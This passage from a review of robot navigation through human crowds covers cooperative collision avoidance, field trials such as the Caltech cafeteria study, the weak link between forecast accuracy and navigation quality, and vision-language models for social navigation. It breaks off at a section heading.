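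The robot looks for the most probable set of paths for everybody, takes the first step of its own path, and then replans. Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on and need 1 m between their centres to pass. Without the other in the way, each would most probably go straight, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in sideways position. If the robot moves the whole 1 m, the relative probability is exp(−1² / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−2), or 0.14. If each moves half a metre, it is exp(−0.5) × exp(−0.5) = exp(−1), or 0.37. The second option is 2.7 times as probable, so the robot moves half a metre and predicts that the person will do the same.

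The assumption that people will help avoid a collision, called cooperative collision avoidance, can be wrong about any particular person. If the person keeps walking straight, each new observation makes it less likely that they will move aside. According to Trautman, this evidence eventually outweighs the initial expectation, and the robot goes round them. By then, it has less room to do so.

Trautman first tested the method on ten walks from the ETH recordings. In each test, the planner received a real pedestrian's start and end points and had to find its own way through the same crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation. But the people in the recorded crowd had already made room for the real pedestrian, and they could not react to the planner. The test could therefore only show that the planner anticipated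 openings people had made for a human.

### Lunchtime at Caltech

To find out whether people would make room for a robot, Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, drove one through a university cafeteria. It had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while between five and thirty people got their lunch. Cameras in the ceiling tracked everyone, but the planners received only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team collected 488 runs over about three months, using five ways of steering:

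- A non-cooperative planner forecast each person separately and steered around the forecasts.
- The basic version of interacting Gaussian processes assumed one known destination per person.
- A multi-goal version learned from earlier tracks where people tended to linger and how they moved between those places.
- A reactive planner drove straight towards the goal and changed only its speed, up to 0.3 m/s.
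- Six human operators drove the robot by remote control.

The test operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. Trautman and colleagues counted these runs as unsafe. The reactive planner and the human operators had no unsafe runs, by design.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share | Unsafe share in the same mix of crowds |
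|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Multi-goal version | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal version. Part of that gap arose because the multi-goal version made more of its runs when the cafeteria was fairly empty. The last column adjusts for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each crowd density to the mix of densities that the non-cooperative planner faced. After this adjustment, the multi-goal version was unsafe about half as often as the non-cooperative planner. The adjusted figures are rough because some of the rates come from only a handful of runs.

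The operator was always Trautman, who had developed the cooperative method and knew which planner was running. Trautman also walked within a few metres of the robot, which may have changed how people behaved around it. Still, the difference between planners was large at medium crowd densities. In one group of runs, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 17 of 21, compared with 2 of 7 for the multi-goal version of the cooperative planner.

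The way the non-cooperative planner failed also supports the freezing argument. It could find no safe route through the middle of the room, so it crept along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid hitting them. The reactive planner stopped when the density rose above about 0.55 people per square metre and waited for the crowd to thin out, so it completed no runs at higher average densities.

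In the conference paper's results, all the planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, and the multi-goal planner was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two densest groups. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the multi-goal planner performed comparably with human operators at close to 1 person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015), puts the limit for comparable performance at 0.8. Even there, the similarity was mainly in travel time. Near that density, the multi-goal planner had to be stopped in four of its nine runs, while the human operators never had to be stopped.

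These densities may not be comparable with those in other studies. Trautman and colleagues scaled them from 0 to 1 and described the top of the scale as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, but people at a density of one per square metre have space between them.

### Games, and learning by trial and error

The closeness term in interacting Gaussian processes is a hand-written formula. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) argue in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that such terms capture only simple interactions and generalise poorly to complicated crowds. Like interacting Gaussian processes, their method forecasts everyone's paths jointly, but it models how people interact differently.

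Another approach uses game theory, in which each party tries to minimize its own losses. The planner looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. Suppose a robot and a person reach a narrow doorway together. If only one waits, it loses 2 s and the other loses nothing. If both go, they block each other and lose 10 s each, and if both wait, they lose 3 s each. The game has two equilibria in which each party makes a definite choice. In one the person goes first, and in the other the robot does. The robot can't tell from the losses alone which one the person has in mind, so it still has to read a signal from the person or send one.

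Planning for everybody at once also takes a lot of computation. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) calculate that if each person can move in eight directions at every step, five people have 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible combinations of moves over ten steps. Early game-theoretic work was correspondingly small in scale. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell combined game theory with the maximum-entropy principle in 2011, but tested the method only on simulated pairs, as Trautman and colleagues note.

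With reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens before the robot is deployed. The robot practises in a simulator, where it receives rewards for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions, and gradually learns which movements lead to higher rewards. It can learn to rely on people's cooperation without anyone writing a formula for it, provided the simulated people cooperate as real ones do.

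Trautman and Patel found signs that simulated people don't react to robots as real people do. A planner called SARL (socially aware reinforcement learning) had no collisions in its developers' simulated tests, but it was unsafe in 17% of 242 runs through crowds from the ETH recordings. A sampling-based version of interacting Gaussian processes also went from no collisions in a simulator to 17% unsafe on the recordings. Trautman and Patel attribute these differences to simulated people who give way too readily. However, the recorded people never give way to the robot, so the recordings may exaggerate the danger from any planner that relies on cooperation.

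*Frozone* takes a different route and does not assume cooperation. In it, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) combine a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning with explicit forecasts from the robot's depth camera. The method works in four steps:

1. It picks out people who are moving across the robot's path in a direction that could box it in.
2. It predicts where they will be a short time later, allowing for the fact that people slow down when they have less space in front of them.
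3. It draws the smallest convex shape that contains all those positions and treats it as a zone where the robot might freeze.
4. It turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the zone.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report that their method reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods in difficult scenes. This suggests that a robot can avoid many freezes by steering away early, before it needs people to cooperate. But they designed the method for crowds of up to about 1 person per square metre, and they accept that beyond some density a robot can hardly eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

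A dense crowd can also block a robot's view of the landmarks it uses to locate itself. Fan, Cheng and colleagues therefore address freezing and getting lost together in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*.

### People who do not give way

A robot that expects help from people may not get it, because some people will not notice the robot. The first version of the cafeteria robot had a camera about 0.9 m above the floor and a laptop on top, and it was nearly invisible to customers in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team added camera arms to give it the bulk of a human torso, then a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

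Other people will notice how the robot behaves and take advantage of it, as RHINO's museum visitors did in 1997. A milder case occurred in the cafeteria trial. One customer stood in front of the robot to inspect it, and the robot turned on the spot to look for a way past. The customer worked out what it was doing and kept moving round to stay in front of it.

People can exploit a robot that always waits without meaning any harm. In the doorway game, someone who knows that the robot will wait does best by always going first. One such person delays the robot by 2 s, but a steady stream of them can hold it there indefinitely. A robot that always went first would avoid this delay, but it would make people wait and would block the doorway whenever someone failed to notice it.

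Trautman and Patel reply that cooperation need not be equal. Their model gives each person a preferred path and a "flexibility", or willingness to depart from it, represented by the variance of the person's Gaussian process. In the head-on example, the two parties share the 1 m in proportion to their variances. If the person's standard deviation is 0.25 m and the robot's is 0.5 m, the variances are 0.0625 and 0.25. The person's share is 0.0625 / 0.3125, or a fifth, so the robot plans to move 0.8 m and expects the person to move 0.2 m.

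Trautman and Patel also dropped the tuned numbers α and h. They argue that any such number adds an assumption about people's flexibility that the observations do not support. Their replacement measures how likely two forecast paths are to collide, using only the means and variances of the forecasts. On the ETH recordings it came close to human walkers in safety and efficiency. It leaves out how people interact with one another, which matters more as crowds get denser.

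The model accounts for differences in how much people yield by treating high variance in the forecast of someone's path as willingness to yield. This measure is questionable because variance shows only how uncertain the forecast is. Someone who weaves about while reading a phone is hard to predict, so the model counts them as flexible, although they may not have seen the robot.

The model also doesn't account for people learning how the robot behaves. If regular customers discover that the robot gives way, they may yield less each week, and a robot that updates its estimates will then yield more. Trautman and Patel acknowledge that flexibility may change even within one encounter and that nobody knows how to measure the change.

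### Showing people what the robot will do

People can cooperate with a robot more easily if they can tell what it is about to do. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's intention from its motion. The definition comes from Dragan and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues apply it to walking encounters. They model the observer's belief with a formula much like the one a robot uses to infer a person's destination:

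P(g* | path) = exp(−C(path, g*)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(path, g)/λ)

Here g* is the robot's true intention, the sum covers every intention the observer considers, and C is the cost of pursuing an intention along the path seen so far. The number λ represents the observer's inattention. It has the opposite effect to the rationality coefficient β, so a high λ leaves the observer unsure no matter what the robot does.

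A legible path maximises P(g* | path), the observer's belief in the true intention after seeing the path. A predictable path maximises P(path | g*), the probability of the path for an observer who already knows the intention. The two can differ, as in the earlier two-door example with a robot at (0, 0) heading for door A at (4, 3) while door B is at (4, −3). With λ = 1, the predictable first step, straight towards A, raises the observer's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.69. A step directly sideways, to (0, 1), raises it to 0.77 because it leads further from B, but makes the whole trip 0.47 m longer. For a distracted observer with λ = 5, the beliefs are only 0.54 and 0.56, so the detour makes the robot's intention barely clearer.

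In a corridor with a destination at each end, the most direct path also makes the robot's destination clearest, so a legible robot has to show something else, such as which side it will pass people on.

In their September 2026 hallway study, Goyal and colleagues also measured how each encounter was resolved. At every moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. They then found the point after which this distance stayed above 0.8 m and recorded how long before the closest approach it occurred. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing each party's velocity changes with what would have happened without them.

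In a second experiment, 45 new participants were distracted while they walked up and down the hallway. They listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone. They rated the mental demand at 8.6 on a 21-point scale and walked at 0.96 m/s, compared with 4.1 and 1.11 m/s for the attentive group. They encountered only three of the five controllers.

| Controller | Conflict resolved before passing, attentive | Robot's share, attentive | Conflict resolved before passing, distracted | Robot's share, distracted |
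|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the side that is emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 2.35 s | 24% |
| Picks the side the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 1.78 s | 23% |
| Picks a side at random and keeps to it | 1.22 s | 18% | not tested | not tested |
| Does not signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 0.81 s | 20% |
| Signals its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | not tested | not tested |

The first controller in the table uses a method called Social Momentum. When two walkers pass each other, they rotate slightly about a shared centre, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the side on which they pass. The robot detects which rotation has begun and moves to strengthen it.

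Signalling a passing side settled encounters earlier in both experiments. Distracted people changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the controller that did not signal, but their ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but its effect on movement was about the same in both groups. People may respond to a robot's motion without paying enough attention to form an opinion of it, or the distraction may have made their ratings less careful.

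Social custom could explain part of the benefit, because a robot that signals a side may also be choosing the side people expect. People and robot passed on the customary side in 69% of all encounters. The controller that picked a side at random used the customary side only about half the time, yet it still resolved conflicts much earlier than the controllers that did not signal a side. So early commitment seems to help even when the robot breaks the custom.

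Even with the best controller, people did about three-quarters of the avoiding. They were paid volunteers meeting one robot that moved at less than a third of their walking speed, so the result does not show how much of it strangers on a pavement would do. Goyal and colleagues also chose the two measures after the experiments, so the measures are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

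### Predicting how people read the robot

The legibility formula relies on an assumption about how an observer reasons. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots*, learned from people's ratings instead. They used 2,964 short recordings of 60 people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments so that participants could rate how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were.

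Diehl and colleagues' model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. They had too little data to infer the arrows reliably, so they drew them by hand. In the diagram, four features of the previous eight seconds affect the two ratings: whether the robot moved towards its goal, whether it turned towards it, which way it faced at first, and how much it turned in total. The ratings and the robot's movement then affect how the follower moves.

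The network achieved an F1 score of 0.75 when predicting whether a person would find the robot's intention clear. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. The best earlier model scored 0.71, although it used more information, including the follower's facial expressions. The improvement was modest and varied considerably from person to person.

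Because the network represents causes, the robot can also use it to work out what it should have done differently. When the predicted competence is low, the robot changes one feature of its behaviour at a time until it finds a similar behaviour that the network predicts has at least a 90% chance of a high rating. Diehl and colleagues showed 80 people overhead videos of the original and altered behaviour. In scenes where the network had correctly predicted a low rating, the average competence score rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. In scenes where it had wrongly predicted a low rating, the score rose from 2.69 to 3.42.

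These gains are in perceived competence. Diehl and colleagues did not test whether the altered behaviour made the robot's intention clearer. The network does not account for walls or other pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenes it sent the robot towards a wall. The people in the altered videos still moved as they had around the original robot, so in some scenes the follower fell increasingly far behind the robot, even though viewers rated the robot as competent.

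## Does better prediction make a robot move better among people?

A robot that predicts people's movements more accurately should be able to plan better paths around them. Researchers test this against recordings of people, in simulators, and in trials where people share a space with a real robot. Each kind of test leaves something out, and the results don't all agree.

### Recordings, simulators and live trials

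Recordings are the easiest way to test a forecast because they already contain what people did next. The ETH and UCY scenes show pedestrians with no robot among them, but JRDB and some other collections include one. SCAND contains recordings of robots that people drove by remote control, and THÖR-MAGNI uses motion capture to track people and mobile robots indoors. But recorded people cannot react when a new planner takes a different path, which was also true in Trautman's tests on the ETH walks. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) therefore regard SCAND and THÖR-MAGNI as valuable for training robots and studying human motion, but not for comparing ways of controlling a robot.

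A simulator's designers must decide how its pedestrians behave. SocNavBench replays recorded walks, and the pedestrians in *SONG* (2026) also follow set paths whatever the robot does. Social-HM3D uses ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), in which each simulated walker picks a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming the others do the same. These walkers can give way far too readily. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in a simulated ORCA crowd, where an agent that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer than agents using ORCA because the rest of the crowd got out of its way.

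Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, measured how much the choice of simulated pedestrians affects a navigation policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements. They turned 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos into a simulator and trained one policy among pedestrians who repeated their recorded walks and another among pedestrians who reacted to the robot according to the social force model. They then tested both policies on new videos.

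| Policy trained among | Success among replayed people | Success among social-force people |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed people | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Social-force people | 75.6% | 88.7% |

The policy trained among simulated people who followed a social-force model lost 13 percentage points when the people stopped reacting to it. Even among social-force people, it did worse than the policy trained on replay. Wang and colleagues think replay works better because it preserves the variety of real speeds, crossings and crowd patterns.

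Replay also distorts results. When Wang and colleagues sent the simulated robot along the route of the person who had filmed each video, the simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of the 20-second episodes. The people filming probably didn't bump into others that often. Some gaps that a person could walk through may have been too narrow in the simulation because of the robot's 0.7 m by 0.5 m footprint or errors in reconstructing positions from video.

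Only trials with people show how they respond to a robot's choices. Trepella and colleagues ran 320 such trials, testing each of eight controllers five times in each of eight staged encounters. The robot failed in 42 trials, usually because it ran out of time, and it hit a person in seven. The ranking of the controllers changed from one encounter to the next. One cautious controller completed all five trials crossing a room with three people, but only one of five when it had to turn into a narrow passage as somebody came out.

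In that passage the cautious controller kept the greatest average distance from people, 0.83 m, but participants gave it the lowest overall rating, 2.38 out of 5. The controller they rated highest, at 3.85, kept an average distance of only 0.50 m and finished three of its five runs. Keeping a greater distance therefore did not guarantee approval. But five runs are too few to establish most of the differences between controllers, as Trepella and colleagues acknowledge. For most encounters, they also told their 30 participants, all aged 20 to 40, to treat the robot as another person and to change course only to avoid a collision.

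Trepella and colleagues had planned to include controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but most of those they tried generalised poorly from simulation to the real robot, and a popular one could make a decision only once every two seconds on the robot's computer.

Few studies compare navigation algorithms by asking people for their opinion. For *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) found 130 papers published between January 2020 and July 2025 and analysed the 85 that met their criteria, which included proposing a navigation algorithm. Sixteen of the 85 surveyed people on the spot, but only six of those surveys also covered another team's algorithm.

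The metrics also varied widely. Chhetri and colleagues list 33, and of the 69 papers that used any metric, 36 gave no reason for their choice. Of the 26 papers that claimed their method outperformed others, 22 used at most two metrics or compared the method with at most two algorithms. With so many metrics available, a new method can look best on one or two without being better overall.

### Falcon and the Social-HM3D scores

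One of the clearest claims for prediction comes from Falcon, which *From Cognition to Precognition* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced along with the Social-HM3D benchmark. The benchmark places a simulated robot in 844 indoor scenes, scanned from real buildings, with up to six people. The people walk at 0.8 to 1.2 times the robot's speed and use ORCA to avoid collisions. The robot knows where its goal is and has a depth camera, but no map.

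Falcon learns by reinforcement learning, losing reward when it hits people, comes within 2 m of them, or gets in the way of their future paths. During training, the network also has to count the people in the scene, locate them, and forecast where they will go. Falcon reached its goal in 55% of episodes, compared with 46% for a planner that followed a fixed shortest route and 39% for a robot that used ORCA itself.

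Falcon also collided with a person in 43% of episodes, and these collisions account for nearly all its failures. It still scored about 90% for respecting personal space, because that score is the share of time steps in which the robot stays at least 1 m from everyone, and a brief collision barely lowers it. An older method, Proximity-Aware, collided with people in 34% of episodes but reached its goal in only 20%.

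Gong and colleagues then trained versions of the network with different combinations of tasks and penalties.

| Added to basic training | Reached the goal | Hit a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| Counting people | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Locating people | 53.2% | 44.1% |
| Forecasting their paths | 54.0% | 43.9% |
| All three tasks | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| All three tasks and the penalties | 55.2% | 43.0% |

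Most of the benefit that Gong and colleagues got from adding forecasting seems to come from making the network take account of people at all, with little extra from predicting their paths. Adding forecasting raised the result from 40.9% to 54.0%, the increase they emphasise, but a network that only had to locate people reached 53.2%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is about the size of the variation between repeated training runs of the full system, which had a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

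Later systems have scored higher. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Falcon-style policy with an added vision-language model, which can interpret images and text. It reached 62.1% on Social-HM3D, but only when the simulated people were frozen while the model worked out what to do, about 2.4 s each time. With more realistic timing the score fell to 56.9%, almost the same as the 56.3% the paper lists for Falcon. The paper also lists 59.5% for another system, NavThinker.

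In a 2025 competition on a private set of about 500 episodes, the winning team reached 66.0%, compared with 54.0% for Falcon (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Team Xiaomi EV-AD VLA*). The winner's robot still hit somebody in 32% of episodes. Xiao and colleagues came second with 65.6%. They added a training task to Falcon in which the network estimates the danger from each person from their current distance, without forecasting. They also trained for about 75 million steps, compared with 10 million for the original Falcon, so longer training may explain part of the improvement.

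Small differences between these scores mean little, because the sources define success differently. Xiao and colleagues count an episode as successful if the robot gets within 1 m of its goal, while *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the organisers' report on the same competition, gives the distance as 0.2 m. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated people do not show higher-level behaviour such as yielding, which a robot in a tight space most needs to anticipate.

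### One controller, five forecasts

The block-building study by Stratton and colleagues, published in January 2026, tested the value of prediction more directly by changing only the robot's forecasts and keeping its controller the same. The 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse carried coloured blocks between tables, while the robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor progress. The routes crossed constantly, and the space was so small that everyone often came within 1.2 m of the robot.

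Each pair worked through five rounds of about three and a half minutes, in an order that varied between pairs. The robot used a different approach in each:

- No prediction: the robot did not perceive people at all.
- Static: it assumed people would stay where they were.
- Constant velocity: it used the usual straight-line forecast.
- Human Scene Transformer: a neural network forecast everyone's movements together, including the robot's.
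- CoHAN: a planner worked out paths for the people and the robot together, assuming that both sides would cooperate equally.

After each round, participants rated their workload and discomfort. Stratton and colleagues also measured how directly and smoothly people walked, and how many goals per second each person and the robot completed. They averaged the person's rate and the robot's to measure team productivity.

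The average displacement errors (ADE) of the four forecasts were:

| Forecast | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant velocity had the lowest error at both sites, ahead of a transformer that had done well in a forecasting competition on JRDB.

Contrary to expectation, people and teams were less productive when the ADE was lower, and ratings of workload and discomfort showed no significant relationship with it. Walking speed could explain the link with productivity, even if accurate forecasts do no harm. Someone who walks quickly finishes more towers and also ends up further from the predicted position whenever a forecast is wrong.

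People sped up and slowed down less when the ADE was lower, the only result that favoured more accurate prediction. But walking pace could also explain this, since slow walkers have less speed to gain or lose.

The robot reached more goals per second when it ignored people than when it used any of the forecasts. Team productivity was also higher than with the transformer or CoHAN, but half of that measure is the robot's own output, and a robot gets more done when it never gives way. People moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, and one participant wrote that it "seemed more predictable", but participants reported more discomfort than with the transformer.

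People moved more smoothly around the robot when it used the transformer than when it used constant velocity or static forecasts, and the transformer received the most positive comments. Its ADE was higher than that of constant velocity, so lower average error cannot be the reason. Stratton and colleagues found that the robot accelerated and braked more gently with the transformer than with constant velocity or CoHAN, and this may be what people noticed.

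The robot's efficiency also tended to conflict with people's, and a more accurate forecast does not determine how to divide the inconvenience between them. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct routes. In Toulouse, people took less direct routes when the robot moved faster.

### Equal errors, opposite choices

Stratton and colleagues grouped forecasts that had nearly the same ADE and found that forecasts within a group still differed widely in how well they matched a person's speed and how directly the person walked. An error in speed and an error in direction can produce the same ADE, as the earlier corridor example showed. Even two errors in speed can lead a controller to opposite choices.

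Suppose a woman walking at 1 m/s is 3 m from the point where her path crosses the robot's, so she will reach it in 3 s. The robot has to drive 1.05 m to get across and clear her path, which takes 3.5 s at 0.3 m/s. It goes first if it expects to be clear before she arrives, and otherwise it waits. Here it should wait, because she will arrive 0.5 s before it could be clear.

| Predicted speed | Errors after 1, 2 and 3 s | ADE | Expected arrival | Robot's choice |
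|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 4.3 s | Goes first and blocks her |
| 1.3 m/s | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 2.3 s | Waits |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 3.75 s | Goes first and blocks her |

The forecasts of 0.7 m/s and 1.3 m/s have the same ADE but lead to opposite choices. The forecast of 0.8 m/s is more accurate than either but still sends the robot into her path. The robot's choice depends on whether the forecast puts her arrival before or after 3.5 s, which ADE does not measure.

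The same problem affects self-driving cars. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found no significant correlation between a predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data and how well a vehicle drove using it. Scoring the best of several forecasts reflected driving performance better, but a substantial gap remained.

### Who does the avoiding

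CoHAN's forecasts depend on people doing their share to avoid the robot. To check whether they did, Stratton and colleagues calculated a responsibility score for each party. A positive score means the party is moving in a way that helps avoid a future collision. Zero means no collision is coming or the party is doing nothing to avoid one, and a negative score means its movement is making a collision more direct.

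| Site | Robot's responsibility towards people | People's responsibility towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

At both sites, people did less than the robot to avoid a collision, and in Michigan they moved, on average, slightly towards one. This fits CoHAN's ADE, which was the worst of the four in Michigan, where people cooperated least, but almost equal to the best in Toulouse. The sites also differed in their robots and participants, so cooperation may not be the only reason CoHAN's results differed.

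In the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, people did about three-quarters of the avoiding. The studies used different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the settings may also have led people to behave differently. Someone who meets a robot head-on in a hallway has to get past it, while someone building a tower can reach around a slow robot to place a block and has little reason to clear its route. A planner designed for a fixed level of cooperation is therefore likely to be wrong in one of these settings.

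The study's conditions also limit how far its results apply. The robot never exceeded 0.3 m/s, about a quarter of walking speed, so people had time to step around it after a bad forecast. Ignoring people would be much more dangerous at higher speeds. All the participants were under 40, and those in Michigan were under 30. A motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's exact position, which removed the errors its own sensors would have made.

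The transformer had also been trained on one of the ETH and UCY scenes, where people mostly walk from one side to the other, and Stratton and colleagues did not adapt it to people turning between tables. They gave the controller only one of the many futures the transformer could generate. The study is good evidence that ADE is an unreliable guide to how well a robot will move, but it can't show that a predictor trained for this kind of work would be no better than assuming people walk in a straight line.

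### A faster robot, with the same result

Poddar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier with a faster robot. Their self-balancing robot moved at 0.8 m/s through a 3.6 m by 4.5 m laboratory space. It predicted people's motion either by assuming constant velocity or by using the neural network Social GAN. The network supplied either one forecast or 20, and the controller averaged its cost function over the forecasts.

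Participants behaved in three different ways. In the cooperative trials, three people walked naturally between the corners. In the others, a single person either walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot or crossed the space and quickly turned back. The average displacement errors were:

| People's behaviour | Constant velocity | Social GAN, one forecast | Social GAN, 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
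| Cooperative | 0.39 m | 0.36 m | 0.26 m |
| Made no attempt to avoid the robot | 0.33 m | 0.39 m | 0.28 m |
| Turned back suddenly | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |

With 20 forecasts, Social GAN had the lowest error every time, but it brought no statistically significant improvement in how far the robot stayed from people or how quickly it reached its goal. Part of its lead may come from the scoring. Poddar and colleagues' graphs show the error of the best of the 20 forecasts. If the figures above do the same, they overstate how accurate the robot's forecasts were. With one forecast, Social GAN had lower error than constant velocity in the cooperative trials and higher error in the other two.

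The study ran only 20 cooperative trials per predictor and 10 of every other kind, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Trials with lower prediction errors tended to be safer and faster, but the results were too scattered to establish a link. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer, more comfortable and more predictable with Social GAN, impressions that distance and travel time would not capture.

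Even with a perfectly accurate network, the robot could make its own forecasts wrong. Social GAN predicted the robot's path together with everyone else's, so whenever the controller chose a different path, the forecasts for the people were based on a path the robot wasn't taking. Poddar and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the predicted path, but other goals, such as keeping clear of people, could outweigh it.

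Before the trials, Poddar and colleagues ran the same comparison in a simulator with ORCA pedestrians. Constant velocity was more accurate than Social GAN, probably because ORCA pedestrians often walk in perfectly straight lines. With real people, Social GAN's 20 forecasts were more accurate, so anyone who had chosen a predictor based on the simulator results would have picked the less accurate one.

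### Where better forecasts have helped

Some studies report large gains. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) compared a learned predictor called Social-Implicit with a constant-velocity predictor on a real robot. The learned predictor's average displacement error was 18% lower. With it, the robot kept 41–75% larger safety margins and reached its goal 21–47% sooner across a range of crowd densities. Its motion was also less jerky.

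These gains may have come more from caution than from the lower ADE. The learned forecasts were broader and more cautious when the robot was moving among people than they had been on recorded data. A controller that allows for more possible movements will keep further from people even if its central forecast is no more accurate. Broad forecasts can also cover every available path, which causes the freezing robot problem, and the robot did lose some efficiency in dense crowds.

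The other favourable results come from simulators. *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) tested several predictors with a planner that models how people respond to the robot. Learned forecasts led to more successful runs and shorter journeys than guessing each person's goal from their current velocity. On Social-HM3D, *SocialNav-Map* (2025) reports collisions with people in 30% of episodes, compared with 42% for Falcon. Removing the component that marks people's predicted positions as moving obstacles caused the largest drop in its overall score, from 61.2 to 56.2. But that comparison does not separate the benefit of forecasting people's paths from the benefit of putting people on the map at all.

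The benefit is easier to see in comparisons with robots that treat moving people as stationary. Wang and colleagues tested their policies on a four-legged robot, in ten trials indoors and ten outdoors. A standard planner that marked people as obstacles but ignored their velocity succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials. It often held its course until someone was close. The policy trained on replayed walks, which received each person's position and velocity, succeeded in 19, and it could slow down or move aside before their paths crossed. The two systems differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to velocity alone. But in the block-building study, where the controller stayed the same, the robot also took less direct routes and reached fewer goals when it assumed that everyone would stand still.

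## Can vision-language models read social situations?

Coordinates alone don't show whether people are in a group or how easily they can move aside. If four people queue at a vending machine about a metre apart, a planner that knows only their positions and speeds may find a gap wide enough for the robot and drive through the queue, whereas a person would walk round the end. A guided tour leaves a similar patch of empty floor between the guide and the visitors. Someone on crutches takes up little more room than anyone else but can't sidestep quickly.

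Engineers cannot write a rule for every social situation a robot might encounter. Vision-language models appeal to roboticists because the models are trained on huge collections of images and text, which include queues, tours and crutches. A robot can send such a model a camera image with a question about what is happening. It then has to turn the answer into movement, in the right place and in time.

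### From an answer to a movement

*Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) surveys ways of connecting these models to robots. The designs differ mainly in how much of the navigation the model does.

In some systems, the vision-language model only chooses among paths. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, use conventional software to map obstacles, forecast people's movements over the next 2.4 s and find three to six distinct routes that avoid both. The software draws these routes on the camera image as numbered lines, and the model picks one based on social convention. The model can choose badly, but the software has already checked every route for collisions.

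In other designs, the model's output changes the penalties that a fast conventional controller uses to choose the robot's movements. VLM-Social-Nav, an earlier system that Cai and colleagues describe, prompts the model for how the robot should move and penalizes departures from its answer. *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalties to a map. The model scores each relevant object from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical for safety), and the software raises the penalty for crossing the floor around it to match. A person walking in the same direction as the robot can get a score of −1, which lowers the penalty near them, so the robot tends to follow.

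A vision-language model can also be part of a network that outputs movement directly. In *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model interprets the camera images, and a second network uses the model's internal features to produce the robot's next five waypoints. Guo and colleagues trained the system on about 4 million routes from internet videos, simulations and real robots, and on 1.2 million images on which people had outlined where it is acceptable to walk.

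The system completed 51 of 60 trials on a four-legged robot at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, compared with 37 for CityWalker, the next best. Its "social compliance" score measures how much of a route stays on pavements, crossings and other suitable surfaces. In simulation it scored 82.5%, compared with 36.1% for CityWalker, but failed runs count as zero and CityWalker failed more often. For successful runs alone, the scores work out at about 96% and 76%. The system has learned to avoid unsuitable surfaces such as lawns, but the score doesn't measure whether it recognises social situations such as a queue.

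### The delay between reasoning and control

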